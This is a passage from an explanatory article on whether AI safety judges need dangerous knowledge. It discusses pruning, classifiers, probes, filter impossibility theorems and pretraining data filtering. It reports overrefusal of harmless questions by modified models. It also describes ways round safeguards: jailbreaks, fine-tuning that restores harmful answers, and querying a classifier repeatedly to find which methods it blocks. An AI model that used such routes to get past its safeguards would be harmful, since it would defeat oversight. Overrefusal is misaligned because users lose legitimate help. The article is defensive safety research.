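where L is the model's loss on the harmful answer, which is high when the model finds that answer improbable. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the strongest negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

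The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, but could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. They also refused more harmless questions about finance. Some refused to say whether a request was harmful, so the researchers had to write the opening of the reply to show that these models could still tell.

Fine-tuning the models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the models also still had the knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recognise harm when it has trouble writing harmful answers, but not that it can do so without dangerous knowledge. The test categories, which included hate speech, malware and physical harm, also mostly require a model to sort harmful content from harmless content. For example, recognising that a request for malware is harmful doesn't require knowing whether the malware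 would run.

### Judges whose knowledge users cannot reach

A developer can also keep the knowledge needed to judge requests away from users by putting it in a separate system. Anthropic describes the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems, although Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The classifiers don't have to match the expertise of the model they guard, because much of the expertise is in the written rules. An expert can write down why one kind of experiment is safe and another is not, and a classifier can learn to apply that distinction without being able to plan either experiment.

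Even a classifier that could assess methods would return only a score, not the reasons for it. The user would learn only whether the request got through, which is much less than a model's answer reveals.

Still, a classifier that blocked only the methods that would work would reveal which ones they are. An attacker could submit the weak model's candidates one at a time until one was blocked. In the earlier example, this would take about 200 requests and trigger a single block, so a rule that suspended accounts after ten blocks would not stop it. If the classifier also blocked methods that would fail, a block would reveal only that the subject is restricted, but honest users who ask about the same methods would get more wrong refusals.

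A model that judges the requests it receives offers less protection, because the same weights hold both the judgment and the dangerous knowledge. A successful jailbreak can get the model to reveal that knowledge. If the weights are public, an attacker can also fine-tune the model, as Orgad and colleagues did.

### Rules that take expertise to apply

A classifier that sorts only by subject blocks too much, as Anthropic's original biology classifier for Fable 5 did. In virology or toxicology, research on treatments and research on weapons can look alike, so a finer rule would have to depend on details that only a specialist can interpret.

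One of Anthropic's cybersecurity rules explicitly requires a judgment of difficulty. Fable 5's classifiers should block searches for software vulnerabilities "not easily found by other widely available models", but allow many searches for those that other models can find. The request alone rarely shows which kind of search it is, because a programmer who asks for a code review doesn't know what it will find. To apply the rule, a classifier would have to estimate from the code how well hidden its flaws are, or wait for the answer and judge how hard they were to find. Either would take nearly the skill of a security expert.

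The correct judgment also changes as other models improve. A classifier trained on last year's standard could block a search that any current model can do, even if it analyzes the code perfectly.

A developer could reduce the expertise required by running several other models on the same code and checking whether they find the same flaw, as Anthropic did after the June bypass of Fable 5. This would measure how hard the flaw is to find instead of relying on someone's judgment, but it would be expensive and probably too slow for live requests.

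Anthropic's later rule, which allows these searches only in source code, is much easier to apply but less exact. It permits a search for a deeply hidden flaw if the user has the source code, and blocks a search for an obvious one if the user doesn't.

Written rules are also limited because someone has to foresee the cases they cover. Experts can describe which known methods are dangerous. But if a model outperforms them and proposes a method that none of them has considered, the rules may not cover it, and the experts may not be able to tell whether it would work.

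Probes avoid some of these problems because they can use what the guarded model has learned about a subject. A probe is only a list of numbers, useless without the model. But the guarded model still needs the knowledge. If a developer removed virology from the model, the probe might have less information to use when scoring a virology question.

### An impossibility result for filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that filters outside a model can fail however well engineers design them. Their main theorem is about a filter that reads prompts before a language model does. It makes four assumptions:

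- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal activity.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a chosen amount of computation.

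Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can tell from the harmless ones. If H and F are again the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that the filter refuses, then

H ≈ F.

On these prompts, the filter therefore does no better than random guessing, whatever its threshold.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that check the model's answers. For any model, there is another model that gives harmful answers an efficient filter cannot distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that harm can be very hard to recognise from an answer, because otherwise a filter would be easy to build. Another theorem covers filters that can rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it.

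These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that vulnerabilities that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but it doesn't help estimate how often today's classifiers fail.

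Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their main theorem depends on computing time and access, not on expertise, which matters for the argument about dangerous knowledge. A fast filter with complete knowledge of chemistry would still fail on the harmful prompts in the theorem, while the theorem would not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, even one with very little knowledge of chemistry.

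The theorem therefore supports giving a judge more computing power, or access to the guarded model's internal activity, which probes have. Ball and colleagues object that if a filter were as powerful as the model, developers would have to align the filter too. This concern is fair, but it is smaller for a classifier that can only return a score, because such a classifier can mistakenly let a harmful answer through but cannot write one.

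### Models trained without the knowledge

The most direct way to test the argument is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and see whether its judgment gets worse. Several groups have done the first step, removing the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main phase of training.

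The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of threat-related biology, though filtering left their general knowledge about the same. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Previous safeguards that were added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

These experiments measured what the models knew and how hard it was to restore the knowledge, but not how well the models recognised dangerous requests. Still, the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A judge with no dangerous knowledge of its own might similarly be able to make decisions by reading expert rules. The result also means that an attacker who already has a dangerous text can get a filtered model to work with it.

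Later work has mostly tried to make the removal more durable or more flexible:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while a model with 1 billion parameters was learning. Restoring it took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines biology knowledge to a chosen part of the model, which developers can then remove.
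- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Switching a module off has nearly the same effect as never having trained on that subject.

Developers of biological models also filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, one such model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants.

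Rathi and Radford came closest to measuring recognition, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their most thorough method replaced each medical token in the training data with a blank marker. The largest model they trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Yet a simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

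The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with blanked tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The method a developer uses to remove knowledge can therefore affect overrefusal as much as the decision to remove it.

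Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That is enough to recognise a filtered subject, but it wouldn't help with finer distinctions within it. When they tested whether the models' internal activity could separate neurology from infectious disease, filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones. A model that had never seen virology might similarly recognise a virology question but be unable to tell vaccine work from weapons work, so it would have to refuse both or answer both. This remains a guess, because Rathi and Radford did not test harmful requests against harmless ones within medicine.

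### Evidence that knowledge improves refusals

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. They trained models to refuse hazardous biology questions, but to answer them when a special marker came before the answer. The developer controls the marker and never uses it for the public. When a user typed the marker, the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

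The table compares this method with training on refusals alone and with RMU, which is designed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The questions were open-ended, and the virology questions came from a general academic exam. Selectivity is 1 − F/H, with F taken from the virology questions.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions refused | Selectivity | Separation (d′) |
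|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | 94.7% | 48.2% | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| Refusals and marked answers | 87.9% | 30.1% | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| RMU | 0.4% | 0.0% | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The model trained on marked answers refused far fewer virology questions than the model trained on refusals alone, but it also refused fewer hazardous ones. Under the bell-curve model, both have the same separation, so a looser threshold could explain the whole difference. Selectivity doesn't show this, because it rises when a model refuses less, even if its separation stays the same.

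The RMU model shows that removing knowledge doesn't by itself produce refusals. It answered almost every hazardous question, usually wrongly, and 13.8% of its answers still contained potentially usable detail. However, nobody had trained it to refuse, so the result leaves open whether a model without the knowledge could learn to.

Lee and colleagues then varied the models' knowledge directly by setting the share of marked answers that were correct between 30% and 100%, keeping the rest of the training the same. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. With longer answers, the correlation was 0.68.

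This is the best evidence for the link because the researchers assigned the training conditions at random, but it has three weaknesses. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8. The measure was again selectivity, so looser thresholds in the models that knew more may explain part of the correlation. The models that knew less were also trained on more false answers, which could have harmed their refusals in other ways.

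Studies of toxic language support the same conclusion as Lee and colleagues' work. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss this work, suspect that a model needs examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but doesn't need precise scientific facts in the same way. That would reconcile these studies with Rathi and Radford's results, though nobody has tested it directly.

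### Does the link hold necessarily?

Better judgment does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. For many requests, the judge only has to recognise the subject and the stated purpose, which small models can often do. For the hardest requests, where harm depends on whether a method would work or how hard a flaw is to find, some part of the system probably needs expert knowledge. But that knowledge can be in the written rules, in a classifier that returns only a score, or in the guarded model that a probe reads.

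A classifier with expert knowledge also adds little danger when the model it guards already has the same knowledge. Fable 5 could help an attacker with biology whether or not its classifier understood biology, so the classifier's knowledge is almost entirely a benefit, provided that users can't query the classifier directly.

The link between good judgment and dangerous knowledge is strongest for models with public weights. A developer cannot force people to run a classifier in front of their own copies, so the model has to judge requests itself. Users can also retrain it to reveal what it knows. Removing the knowledge makes the model safer to release but may make its refusals less precise. Developers who keep their weights private could put the knowledge in separate modules, then switch the virology module off in the model the public uses and leave it on in a copy that only scores requests.

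No published experiment has measured how much judgment a model loses when its dangerous knowledge is removed. Roland and colleagues' modular models would suit such an experiment well, because researchers could test the same model with its virology module on and off. They would need pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, that only a specialist could tell apart, and a panel of experts to label them. They would train both versions of the model to score the requests, then compare d′ instead of refusal rates so that they don't mistake a change of threshold for better judgment.

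About 200 requests of each kind should be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% at the same false positive rate. The researchers should also repeat the test with expert rules in the prompt. If the version without virology did as well as the other version once it had the rules, developers could build good judges that hold no dangerous knowledge. If it still did worse, the first step of the argument would be true for these requests, and developers would have to decide where to keep the knowledge.
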